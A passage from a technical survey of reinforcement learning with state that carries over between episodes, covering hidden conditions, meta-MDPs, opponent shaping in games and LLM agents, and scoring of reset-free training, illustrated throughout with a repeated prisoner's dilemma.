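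The repeated dilemma fails the condition. In Krueger and colleagues' transition rule, the next state is the current action, so cooperating and defecting lead to different states whatever the current state, and no state qualifies as terminal.

A stationary distribution still exists. If the agent defects with probability p, the previous action is a defection in a fraction p of all steps, and the average reward per step is −p/2. But Theorem 4 no longer connects this average to the return from a fixed starting distribution. If it did, the average reward would equal the expected return, because every episode lasts one step. When a fair coin decides the previous action, though, the expected return of an episode is (p − 1)/2.

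| | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Return of one episode after a fair coin** | −1/2 | 0 |
| **Average reward per step without resets** | 0 | −1/2 |

The two measures agree only at p = 1/2 and rank the policies in opposite orders. In the earlier example, the ranking of A and B reversed because their episodes had different lengths. Here all episodes have the same length, and the reversal comes entirely from the carried state.

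### Full and partial resets

Now suppose the dilemma has a full reset after every tenth choice. The reset is one extra step with no reward, on which the agent's action has no effect and a fair coin sets the previous action stored in the state. The state must now also include the position in the sequence. The boundaries between single choices still fail homogeneity, but the extra step satisfies it, so an episode in Huang's sense runs from one full reset to the next and contains ten choices. Its expected return is −1/2 for an agent that always cooperates and −9/2 for one that always defects. Both agents take 11 steps per episode, so cooperation is better on either measure.

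Episode boundaries can be redrawn the same way for robots. If each attempt lasts 20 steps and someone resets the whole environment every 400 steps, the homogeneous episode is the full 400 steps, which contain 20 attempts. In the reaching task of Wan and colleagues, the new target every 50 steps is only a partial reset. In their variant where each step has a 0.001 probability of a full reset, an episode between full resets lasts 1,000 steps on average and covers about 20 targets. A training run of 3 million steps then contains 60,000 targets but only about 3,000 independent episodes.

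Redrawing the episode this way makes Theorem 4 hold again for the long stretches. The objective boundary stays the same, and a designer can still score each attempt separately.

### Hidden episodes in continuing tasks

Huang also applies the argument in reverse, to continuing tasks. Researchers often assume that these are ergodic, meaning that under every policy the process converges to a single stationary distribution. This requires states to which the process keeps returning. Huang suggests that these states act as hidden terminal states, which would make an ergodic continuing task episodic. On this view, a purely continuing task could not be ergodic.

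Under a fixed policy, the process starts afresh each time it returns to the same full state. *Loop Estimator for Discounted Values in Markov Reward Processes* (2020) calls the stretches between visits to a chosen state loops, and uses their being independent and identically distributed. Subramanian and Mahajan (2018), in *Renewal Monte Carlo*, base a learning algorithm on returns to a designated start state. They express a policy's performance as the expected discounted reward of a cycle divided by its expected discounted time. This ratio is a discounted counterpart of Theorem 4.

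The repeated dilemma also has hidden episodes. If the agent defects with probability p = 1/2 and a new episode starts after every cooperation, half of the episodes consist of a single cooperation, with a reward of 0. The other half begin with a defection that gives a reward of 1/2, and the remaining steps, up to and including the next cooperation, have an average total reward of −3/2. The expected return is −1/2 and the average length is 2, so the average reward per step is −1/4, which matches −p/2.

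However, these episodes do not satisfy Huang's definition of homogeneity. The agent's action still matters in the state where they begin, so they are independent only once the policy is fixed. If the agent always defects, it never returns to that state and the hidden episode never ends. The whole state, including everything carried over, must also recur. This may be rare, and with continuous quantities such as joint angles it may never happen exactly.

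Hidden episodes also do not have to match the cycles in which an algorithm learns. In *Direct Sample-Average Learning for Queueing Control* (2026), the algorithm does not reset the queue between learning cycles, so each cycle starts with the queue left by the previous one, and successive observations can depend on one another. The analysis divides the same process at the points where the queue's behaviour starts afresh, and one learning cycle can contain several of these independent stretches.

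## Hidden conditions that carry over from one episode to the next

In the repeated dilemma, the agent never observes the carried state, although that state determines which rewards the agent can get. Other tasks also have hidden conditions, such as the wear in a robot's motors or the habits of a driver whom an autonomous car meets every morning. The rule that sets the hidden condition at the start of each episode determines whether the condition links one episode to the next and whether the agent can influence that link.

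### One process with a hidden state

Let wᵢ be the hidden condition in episode i, and suppose it stays fixed until the episode ends. Within the episode, the next state and the reward depend on s, the action and wᵢ. At the boundary, the environment redraws s from its fixed distribution and sets the new hidden condition by a rule

wᵢ₊₁ ~ f( · | wᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ, the trajectory, is the record of states, actions and rewards in episode i. The whole sequence of episodes is then one POMDP, with full state (s, w) and w hidden. If f uses something from the middle of the trajectory, the state must also store that until the boundary, since the Markov property leaves no other way for it to have an effect.

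In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) start from a sequence of POMDPs, one per episode. They note that chaining these gives a single "mega" POMDP, but they keep the episodes separate because methods for one endless process usually assume that it can return to every state. A health system, one of their examples, can't return to a past year. If conditions change by a fixed rule, each pair of neighbouring episodes is another example of that rule.

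### Three rules for the hidden state

The simplest rule draws a new w from a fixed distribution regardless of the past, so f(w′ | w, τ) = P(w′). This is the *hidden-parameter MDP* of *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), in which each task instance has its own parameter, drawn at the start and constant until the next instance. Strictly, the parameter belongs with s because nothing carries over, but keeping the letter w makes the rules easier to compare. Episodes are independent only if each one is a new instance. In the maze trials, several episodes share an instance, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) points out that in such trials the agent keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

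A *self-evolving* state depends on its own previous value but not on the agent, so f(w′ | w, τ) = p(w′ | w). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) call a problem with such a state a *dynamic-parameter MDP*. One of their examples is weather, since a clear sky now makes rain unlikely soon after. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to reach a target it can't see, and the target moves half a radian around a circle after every episode, wherever the arm went. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, calls such change passive and finds it in the clear majority of experiments on agents that never stop learning.

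A *responsive* state follows the full rule, including its dependence on the trajectory. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) applies the rule to a partner or opponent whose strategy is w. If an autonomous car brakes for no apparent reason, the driver behind may follow it patiently today and overtake it tomorrow. The full rule also covers states that change both on their own and in response to the trajectory, such as the condition of motors that corrode with age and wear out faster under hard use.

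Later papers differ in what the state responds to and when. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) models a user of a recommender system whose engagement g changes after every question by g′ = αg + βu. The number u depends on whether the user likes the item in the question, dislikes it or doesn't know it, β is the user's sensitivity, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly earlier effects fade. The single number g stands in for the whole history of questions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) allows a partner's strategy to change within an episode, by a rule whose inputs include both players' actions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines "endogenous non-stationarity" as a shift in dynamics or rewards caused by the strategic responses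 that deploying a policy provokes. Read literally, that includes responses to what the policy would do in situations that have not yet come up, and no trajectory records that behavior.

### The repeated dilemma under each rule

The rewards of the dilemma stay the same, and only the rule for w changes. The value of w can be redrawn by a fair coin, flip with probability 0.1 after each episode whatever the agent does, or equal the previous action. The last column gives the correlation between the returns of neighbouring episodes for an agent that picks each action by tossing a coin.

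| Rule for w | Always defect, average return | Always cooperate, average return | Correlation of neighbouring returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Redrawn by a fair coin** | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| **Flips with probability 0.1** | 0 | −1/2 | 0.64 |
| **Equals the previous action** | −1/2 | 0 | −0.4 |

With the flipping state, an agent that always defects gets a return of 1/2 when w is "cooperate" and −1/2 when w is "defect". A return of 1/2 is followed by another with probability 0.9, and the correlation between returns n episodes apart is 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.11 after ten episodes, so the episodes are dependent. But if the agent had cooperated in one episode, that episode's return would have been 1/2 lower and no other return would have changed. This is cross-episode dependence without cross-episode influence, and defecting is the best policy no matter how many episodes the objective sums over.

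A correlation between returns is not enough to establish that one episode influences the next, nor is it necessary for influence. When w equals the previous action, an agent that always defects gets −1/2 in every episode after the first. Its returns never vary, so they show no correlation, even though cooperating once would have raised the next return by 1. If the agent instead chooses its actions by coin toss, the correlation is negative, because cooperating lowers one return and raises the next.

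### Belief and memory

An agent that can't see w can still estimate it. Its *belief* bᵢ(w) is the probability that the hidden condition in episode i is w, given everything the agent has experienced so far. At the end of an episode the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which gives a revised probability b⁺ᵢ(w), and then applies the transition rule:

bᵢ₊₁(w′) = Σ_w f(w′ | w, τᵢ) b⁺ᵢ(w)

In the dilemma, the agent can work out w exactly from its action and reward, but only after the episode. If w was "cooperate", the agent's belief that w will be "cooperate" in the next episode is 1/2 when a fair coin sets w anew each time, and 0.9 when w changes with probability 0.1. When w equals the agent's previous action, the belief is 1 if the agent has just cooperated and 0 if it hasn't.

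A policy can take the belief b as an input alongside s. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) do this in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*. They point out that the transition probabilities and rewards of the pair (s, b) do not depend on the unknown w. Planning with (s, b) therefore accounts for both the reward and the information that an action yields.

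The dilemma itself gives no reason to remember anything. Defecting earns 1/2 more in the current episode whatever w is, and an agent can raise its later returns by always cooperating, which takes no memory. Memory matters when the best action depends on w. Suppose that each one-step episode pays 1 if the action matches w and 0 otherwise. The best long-run averages are then:

| Rule for w | Without memory | With memory |
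|---|---|---|
| **Redrawn by a fair coin** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Flips with probability 0.1** | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| **Equals the previous action** | 1 | 1 |

Memory of earlier episodes is useless when w is redrawn, although in a longer episode the agent could still work out w from the first few steps. Memory of earlier episodes helps most with the self-evolving state. With the responsive state, the agent can do without this memory by always taking the same action, which makes w predictable.

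Xie, Harrison and Finn found a similar pattern. SAC, which had no model of the hidden condition, settled on an average behaviour. SLAC, which estimates the condition afresh from the first steps of each episode, did well in some episodes and badly in others. Their method, LILAC, learns how w changes between episodes and gives the policy a prediction of w before each episode begins. It earned higher and steadier returns in all four of their environments, and its performance hardly depended on whether the target moved by 0.2 or 0.8 radians at a time. When the target stayed still, LILAC and SAC did equally well, as expected, because there was no change to predict.

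Old memories can also mislead the agent. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, w stays constant for a random time and then changes without warning to an unrelated value, possibly in the middle of an episode. The agent then needs a belief about both w and the time of the last change, so that it can discard earlier data. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt by using a stored history instead of retraining, notes that some benchmarks erase this history whenever the task changes. These benchmarks test how fast an agent adapts from a clean start, but not whether it can tell which of its memories are out of date.

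### Adapting to a partner and steering it

With a responsive state, an agent can predict w and choose the best response, or it can also act so as to bring about a better w. In Xie, Losey and colleagues' method, LILI, a neural network predicts the partner's next strategy from the last interaction. The policy π takes this prediction as an input and maximizes

Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, wᵢ) ]

The inner sum runs over the steps of one interaction and the outer sum over all interactions. Because the objective extends across interactions, an action gets credit for its effect on the partner's later strategies. A "no influence" version, trained for comparison, has the same prediction network but an objective that counts only the current interaction.

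They tested both versions in air hockey between two robot arms. The learning robot blocked shots, and its opponent aimed left, middle or right, changing its aim after every shot to avoid where the blocker had last been. A block earned 1 point, or 2 on the left. Random movement stopped 18 percent of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44 percent of the last 100 shots, while LILI stopped 91 percent.

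The comparison with the "no influence" version distinguishes the effect of steering the opponent from that of adapting to it. Against that version, the opponent aimed equally often in all three directions, and the average reward was 1.0 ± 0.05 per shot. Against LILI, the opponent aimed left 41 percent of the time, and the average reward was 1.15 ± 0.05. The opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so at most half its shots could go left. LILI came fairly close to that limit by positioning itself so that the opponent alternated between left and middle.

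A simulated chase shows what happens when an agent assumes that a hidden state changes on its own, when in fact it responds to the agent. A hidden target moves one step clockwise around a circle if the agent ends the interaction inside the circle, and one step counterclockwise if it ends outside. LILAC, whose model leaves out the agent's behaviour, learned to wait in the centre. The "no influence" version of LILI reached the target accurately each time. Full LILI learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target near the agent's starting point and shortened every later trip. The missing input may not be the only reason LILAC did poorly. In a moon-landing task where the target alternated between two places regardless of what the agent did, which fits LILAC's assumptions, it still did no better than SAC. Xie, Losey and colleagues suspect that LILAC is difficult to train.

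Steering also proved fragile with people. Full LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when human players shot less precisely than the robot. Against an expert human, the researchers used the "no influence" version, which stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for SAC. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) later trained a robot with several simulated partners. Some reacted to the robot, while another cycled through its strategies regardless. The robot used the last four interactions to identify which kind it was facing. In a study with 18 people, a version of the method that adapts to new partners learned within 35 interactions to pass blocks so that people built the tower it was rewarded for, without knowing which tower that was. However, the researchers had told each person which stacking rule to follow, so the study is weaker evidence of how people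 would react if left to themselves.

An agent can also steer a partner simply to make it predictable. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) add a penalty for any change in the partner's estimated strategy between interactions. If the strategy stops changing, the agent faces an ordinary MDP and can learn the best response more easily. A stable strategy may still be bad for the agent. In the repeated dilemma, always defecting and always cooperating both hold w constant, but the two resulting values of w give rewards that differ by 1. Wang and colleagues therefore expect no long-run loss only if the agent can hold the partner to a strategy that is at least as good for the agent as every other.

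### Telling influence from drift in logged data

If the agent always took the same action a, records of past episodes can't show whether w is self-evolving or responsive. With a fixed, the rule f(w′ | w, a) depends only on w, so a self-evolving state would fit the records just as well. In the dilemma, a log of constant defection and constant returns of −1/2 fits both a state that copies the last action and a state that is stuck at "defect" forever. The two explanations differ only in what would have followed cooperation, which the log doesn't contain. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) gives a similar example of two situations that differ only if the agent acts, so an agent that always waits can never tell them apart.

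Varying the actions is not enough to test whether they affect the state if the actions themselves follow the state. In the example where the state flips with probability 0.1, suppose the agent cooperates whenever its last reward revealed that w had been "cooperate". The next state then matches the agent's action 82 percent of the time, although the action has no effect on it. If the agent chooses by coin toss instead, the match rate falls to 50 percent, and the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024. A state that copies the last action would match every time. Because the state in this example can be worked out from the rewards, comparing episodes with the same w but different actions would also be enough. Usually w stays uncertain, so random actions are the safer test. Causal graphs show more generally which comparisons suffice.

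Mistaking an agent's influence on later episodes for external drift can reduce its long-run reward. Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and slightly reduces the next day's reward for both. A method that treats the decline as external will choose running every day and continue the damage, although walking is better in the long run. If the robot mostly ran while the data were collected, the recorded reward for walking also falls, which could suggest that walking would not stop the decline.

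Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, therefore reweights the records twice. The first reweighting estimates the reward a new policy would have received under the conditions of each past episode. The second estimates how those conditions would have changed if the new policy had been acting. Both need records from an old policy that was reasonably likely to take every action the new policy is likely to take. In a simulation of the robot, the old policy mostly walked and the new one ran more often, and OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster after the switch. Its estimates became less reliable when conditions changed quickly. OPEN also assumes that a policy's current performance is enough to predict how its performance will change, which may fail if two kinds of hidden damage lower current reward equally but develop differently.

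Online companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of a service. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that can send a driver from either of two regions. The choice affects which drivers are free for later customers, but traditional tests treat each observation as independent of the earlier ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats independence as a hypothesis to test while the agent learns. If some parts of the state are known to be beyond the agent's control, the test can leave them out and check only for effects on the rest, which requires less data.

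## Treating each episode as one step of a larger decision problem

When a hidden condition responds to the agent, the policy that the agent follows in one episode helps to set the conditions of the next. A *meta-MDP* represents this by treating each episode as a single step of a larger decision process. It has the same components as an ordinary MDP, one level up:

- The *meta-state* is whatever survives the boundary between episodes, which is the carried state w.
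- The *meta-action* is the policy π that acts throughout the next episode.
- The *meta-reward* is the return of that episode.
- The *meta-transition* gives the probability of each carried state at the start of the following episode.

Let G(τ) be the return of a trajectory τ, and let f be the rule that sets the next w. Averaging over the trajectories that π produces from a fresh draw of s gives the expected meta-reward and the meta-transition:

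R̄(w, π) = E[G(τ)]

P̄(w′ | w, π) = E[f(w′ | w, τ)]

The steps inside an episode do not appear in the larger problem. Each episode counts as one step, however long it lasts, so the larger problem adds up return per episode rather than reward per time step.

In the repeated dilemma, the meta-state is the previous action and the meta-action is the probability p of defecting. The expected meta-reward is p/2 after cooperation and p/2 − 1 after defection. The next meta-state is "defect" with probability p, so the influence of one episode on the next is now an ordinary state transition.

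### Opponents that learn between episodes

The carried state can be another player's policy. *Opponent shaping* means acting to steer what another player learns, and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) formulates it as a meta-game of this kind. One of the paper's games is a prisoner's dilemma between two separate players, who play many rounds per episode and see each other's previous move. In each round, both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

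Every episode starts a new game, but the opponent keeps what it has learned. After each episode, a *naive learner* changes its policy parameters φ to

φ′ = φ + α∇R(φ, ψ)

where ψ is the other player's policy, R is the learner's own return, ∇R is the direction in which changing φ raises that return fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The learner treats ψ as a fixed part of the environment. For the shaping agent, this update is the meta-transition. The meta-state is the pair of policies from the last episode, the meta-action is a new ψ, and the agent trains to maximize its total return over 100 episodes. Then both players start again with random policies.

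Against a naive learner, the shaping agent averaged −0.51 per round and its opponent −2.14. Two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98 each, close to the result of constant defection. The shaping agent began by copying its opponent's last move until the opponent cooperated often enough, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The opponent could have secured −2 by always defecting, but it learned one update at a time and never fully reached its best response. An older method, LOLA, averaged only −1.30 against the same learner, although it had an exact model of how that learner updates. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because LOLA looks ahead only one update.

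The size of the advantage also depends on how the shaping agent trains. Lu and colleagues tried two optimization methods and reported the better result. The other method gave the agent −0.745 and its opponent −1.69. When two shaping agents trained against each other, on a schedule that began with naive opponents, they learned to cooperate and got about −1 each.

### Trials in which the task stays the same

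Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to learn new tasks quickly, also joins many episodes into one larger problem. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) models this problem as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the task, such as which unfamiliar kitchen a robot cook has to find its way around. When an ordinary episode ends, the POMDP moves to a new starting state in the same task. One episode of the POMDP is therefore a whole trial, and a new task begins only with the next trial. *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) describes a trial of K episodes as a single task in which the first K − 1 attempts to end it only cause a reset.

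| | Opponent shaping | Meta-reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **One step of the larger problem** | A whole episode | An ordinary time step |
| **What the agent chooses at each step** | A policy for the next episode | An ordinary action |
| **Carried state outside the agent** | The other players' policies | The identity of the task |
| **Agent's effect on that state** | Can steer it | None |

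The robot cannot change which kitchen it is in, so an early episode affects a later one only through what the robot remembers.

The designer also has to decide how much each episode counts. Beck and colleagues allow some free episodes at the start of a trial, in which the agent can explore without its returns counting. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, uses the improvement in return over the previous episode as the meta-reward. Without a discount, these improvements add up to the return of the last episode, though *MAGE* does apply a discount. In the repeated dilemma, an agent scored only on the last episode should cooperate in the next-to-last and defect in the last, and its actions before those two episodes do not affect its score.

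### The discount between episodes

A more common choice is to count every episode but give later ones less weight. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* uses one discount factor within an episode and another, written δ here, between episodes. The return of an action is then

G = g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …

where g₀ is the discounted reward from that action to the end of its own episode, g₁ is the return of the next episode, and so on. This differs slightly from White's soft termination, which multiplies the discounts of all the steps in between. Here the next episode has the same weight for the first action of the current episode as for the last.

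When δ = 0, only g₀ remains, so the objective is the per-episode one. In the repeated dilemma, each cooperation adds δ − 1/2 to the discounted total, whatever the agent does in other episodes, so cooperating is better only when δ is above 1/2, as under soft termination. If the immediate effect of cooperating is written as Krueger and colleagues' parameter β, the threshold is −β.

The table gives the discounted totals over an endless sequence whose first episode follows a cooperation.

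| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **0.4** | 0 | 1/6 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0 | −1/4 |
| **0.9** | 0 | −4 |

In the language-model experiments, the best δ was 0.6 for a box-pushing puzzle and an online shopping task, and 0.9 for Minesweeper. In the repeated dilemma, either value would make cooperation optimal in every episode except the last in each trial.

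In an undiscounted trial of E episodes, the first of which follows a defection, an agent that always defects gets a total of −E/2. Each cooperation before the last episode raises the total by 1/2. As with ten episodes, the best plan is therefore to cooperate E − 1 times and then defect, which gives a total of −1/2 for any E. When E = 1, the objective is the same as the per-episode objective, and the best plan is to defect.

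### What the agent can remember

To follow this plan, the agent has to know which episode is the last. The dilemma gives it no observations, so it needs a memory that lasts across episodes, at least to count them. An agent whose memory is cleared at every boundary has to defect with the same probability in every episode. For E > 2 episodes, always cooperating is the best of these constant policies and beats always defecting by (E − 2)/2.

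The next table shows the best policy and its ten-episode total in each case, again starting after a defection.

| | Each episode scored separately | Total over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory cleared between episodes** | Always defect: −5 | Always cooperate: −1 |
| **Memory kept** | Always defect: −5 | Cooperate nine times, then defect: −1/2 |

Keeping memory across episodes allows more policies, because the agent's actions can then depend on earlier episodes. Summing reward over more episodes adds no new policies, but it changes which policy is best. In the dilemma, most of the difference comes from the longer sum.

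In one of Alver and Precup's experiments, the agent benefits from remembering earlier episodes. Each episode is a single pull of one of two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they keep these roles for a trial of ten pulls. An agent with lasting memory averaged 9.5 per trial, because it guessed once and then always chose the right lever. An agent whose memory was cleared after each pull also averaged 9.5, but only because the researchers told it which task it was in after the first pull. Without that help it could expect only 5. The number of rewards summed in the agent's objective makes no difference here, because the first pull identifies the right lever whichever one the agent tries.

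Many experiments change both the information passed between episodes and the objective. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, a language model was trained on sequences of Minesweeper attempts, with notes passed from one attempt to the next and credit passed back. It succeeded at the first attempt 44.1 percent of the time and within three attempts 74.4 percent of the time. The best model with ordinary training, which treated attempts as independent, reached 52.0 and 55.1 percent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over three attempts came from the notes and how much from the longer objective. The content of the notes also mattered, since keeping only the model's written reflections on earlier attempts gave 80.5 percent within three attempts, better than keeping the reflections along with a full record of the attempts.

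### History and context in language-model agents

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of memory that a shaping agent can use. *History* is what has happened so far in the current episode, which lets the agent reward or punish an opponent's recent moves. *Context* is what has happened across the episodes of a trial, which shows how the opponent is learning. The paper's agent, Shaper, is a single neural network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it after each trial.

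In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In tests on this game with two-round episodes, clearing Shaper's memory between episodes cut its average reward from 0.5 to 0. With 100-round episodes, clearing the memory made no difference, because the agent could work out the opponent's current policy from history alone.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) apply the same distinction to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their shaping agent's prompt includes the last round's moves as history and a running count of each combination of moves in the trial as context. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updates its weights after each episode to raise its return per episode, while the shaping agent updates only after the trial, to raise its total return over the trial.

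In a prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and each got a reward of 1.00 per round. After training with a shaping agent, the opponent got 0.10 and the shaping agent 3.96. But when the researchers changed the shaping agent's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the opponent's average rose to 2.86, even though the opponent's own reward for each outcome stayed the same.

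As a control, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of all the moves in the current episode, but this did not produce shaping. The learner lacked both the context from earlier episodes and the longer objective, so the comparison cannot establish which one mattered. All the experiments used one small model and games with two moves per player, and the players did not converse.

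### The size and the end of the larger problem

The meta-state has to include everything that survives the boundary, which can be an enormous amount. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, replace the continuous policies of the meta-game with points on a grid. If each of n players has a table with one number for every combination of state and action, and there are d such combinations, the number of meta-states is at most

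(2√(nd)/λ + 1)ⁿᵈ

where λ is the spacing of the grid. A single round of matching pennies has n = 2 and d = 2. With a spacing of 0.1, the formula allows 2.8 million meta-states. There can also be about 860 meta-actions, so a table with a value for every pair could have 2.4 billion entries.

Even for this game, Fung and colleagues could not fit the table in memory, so they used the most recent moves as the meta-state. Their upper bound on the experience their algorithm needs still grows 16-fold with each extra round remembered, though other methods may need less. Lu and colleagues use neural networks, so they need no table, but in a larger game their agent sees only the record of the last episode, not the opponent's parameters. The meta-MDP is then a POMDP, and the agent has to infer part of the meta-state.

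The larger problem also needs an endpoint, and as with an ordinary episode, the question is whether effects carry over past it. Lu and colleagues give both players new random policies after every 100 episodes, so the players are reset where the objective ends. Garcia Segura and colleagues appear to initialize the players only once, at the start of training. If so, the opponent's weights carry over from one trial to the next, and the shaping agent continues to influence the opponent after the trial that its objective covers.

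Suppose that the repeated dilemma is run in ten-episode trials, one after another without a reset. The best plan for each trial taken separately is to cooperate nine times and then defect, but every trial after the first then begins after a defection and earns −1/2. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 in each of those trials. In single episodes, always defecting also earned −1/2 and always cooperating also earned 0, so grouping episodes into trials has moved the dilemma from between episodes to between trials.

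## Scoring an agent whose episodes start where the last one ended

A robot learning to close a door needs the door open at the start of each attempt. In ordinary episodic training, a person or a script opens it. In *reset-free* training, this happens very rarely or never, so the robot must also learn to open the door, although it gets reward only for closing it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal framework for this kind of training, with two ways to score the result.

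### Deployment and continuing scores

In the framework, the environment draws its start state once, from a distribution ρ, and then keeps running. At each step t, the learning algorithm uses its experience so far to produce an action and a policy πₜ, its best guess at how to do the task. The action need not come from πₜ. For example, an agent learning to close a door may open it to practice closing it again, even though opening it would be a mistake in the finished task.

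The *deployment score* rates the guesses. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π from a start state drawn from ρ, and let π* be the policy with the highest J. The score is the total shortfall

Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

so a low score means that the algorithm found a good policy early. The runs that measure J are separate from training, and the algorithm does not learn from them. The *continuing score* ignores πₜ. It is the long-run average of the rewards that the agent collected while it was learning. For a cleaning robot, the deployment score measures how well it could clean a messy home after training, and the continuing score measures how clean it kept the home throughout.

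The two scores can rank policies in opposite orders. In the repeated dilemma, always cooperating has the better continuing score, but always defecting does better in deployment if each test is a single step after a fair coin flip.

Sharma and colleagues found similar disagreements in simulated robots that were reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. In one task, a gripper had to move a mug to a marked place. An ordinary algorithm reached a deployed return of 0.32 out of 1 and collected a reward of 0.012 per step in training. R3L, a method that alternates between doing the task and seeking out unfamiliar states, reached 0.96 in deployment but collected only 0.001 per step. The ordinary algorithm was rewarded for staying at the goal, while R3L kept leaving to explore. The two scores did not conflict in the door task, where a method called VaPRL reached 0.94 in deployment and also had the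 highest training reward, 0.574 per step.

Many reset-free methods alternate between two controllers, one that does the task and one that returns the agent to a good starting state, so each controller starts wherever the other stopped. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that the learner should treat a switch as a truncation and keep its estimate of later value. Otherwise the values it learns for one controller depend on how the other behaves, because both affect when the switches happen.

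An artificial boundary can still help when resets are rare. A simulated cheetah and a simulated fish both learned worse as Sharma and colleagues increased the number of steps between resets from 1,000 to 200,000. They then dropped the estimate of later value from the learning target at every thousandth step, without resetting anything. This fixed the problem for the cheetah, which only has to keep running. It was not enough for the fish, which has to reach a target and must swim away from it before it can practise again.

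Under the deployment score, resets during training only help the agent learn. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) notes that random returns to the start change the training trajectories but not the rewards or the definition of value. The best policy therefore stays the same, at least for an agent that can choose its action separately in every state. The choice of ρ matters more. When Sharma and colleagues tested mug-moving policies from evenly spread start states, performance fell by 37.4 percent for the policy trained with frequent resets, and by 14.3 and 2 percent for two policies trained almost without resets.

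### Why every episode must allow a policy without resets

Nguyen and Cheng, whose robot starts each episode where it ended the last one unless it needs human help, keep the episode as the unit of scoring. They want to keep two quantities low, the number of such resets and the *regret*, which is the gap between what a comparison policy would have earned and what the learner earned. If xₖ is the start state of episode k, πₖ the learner's policy in that episode, and v(π, x) the expected return of an episode that starts in x under policy π, the regret over K episodes is

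max over π of Σₖ [v(π, xₖ) − v(πₖ, xₖ)]

where π ranges over the policies that avoid resets in every episode. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap per episode shrinks to zero. For problems with a certain linear structure, Nguyen and Cheng's algorithm keeps both the regret and the number of resets to the order of √K, up to logarithmic factors.

The comparison needs at least one policy that avoids resets from every start state that comes up, and Nguyen and Cheng assume that one exists. Assuming this only for the first episode would not be enough. Suppose that some actions in the first state are safe and others lead to a reset, and the learner cannot know which. For any algorithm, one can construct a problem in which it takes an unsafe action with some fixed probability, say 1/2. The reset then puts the robot in a state where every action leads to another reset. A safe policy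 existed for the first episode, but with probability 1/2 every later episode ends in a reset, so the expected number of resets grows in proportion to K.

The assumption therefore rules out mistakes that make all later episodes hopeless. Nguyen and Cheng consider it reasonable because a person who resets a robot normally puts it somewhere it can keep working.

### Regret with the start states taken as given

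Both terms in the regret formula start from xₖ, the state the learner's own behaviour led to. The comparison policy therefore has to start there too, even if it would never have ended the previous episode in such a state. If the agent causes a bad start, its reward falls but its regret does not increase as a result.

Nguyen and Cheng accept that the learner determines the start states because a reset would have moved the robot out of any state that was useless for comparison. Every trap counts as a state that needs a reset, so the learner cannot achieve low regret by staying in one. This argument covers useless starts, but not starts that are usable and merely worse. In the repeated dilemma, no state needs a reset, so their assumption holds under every policy. Always defecting has zero regret there, even though a start after defection is worth 1 less than a start after cooperation.

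The same thing happens in lifelong learning, where an agent faces a long series of different tasks. Amani, Yang and Cheng (2022), in *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, let an adversary choose each task and start state in response to what the agent has done. In one of their examples, a household robot breaks a glass of water instead of delivering it, and the user will probably then tell it to clean up. Their regret counts the failed delivery. In the next episode, however, the best possible policy also starts with broken glass on the floor, so a robot that cleans up perfectly has no regret for that episode. Their guarantee can hold for any sequence of tasks, including one the agent caused, because regret takes each start state as given.

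### Standard regret and policy regret

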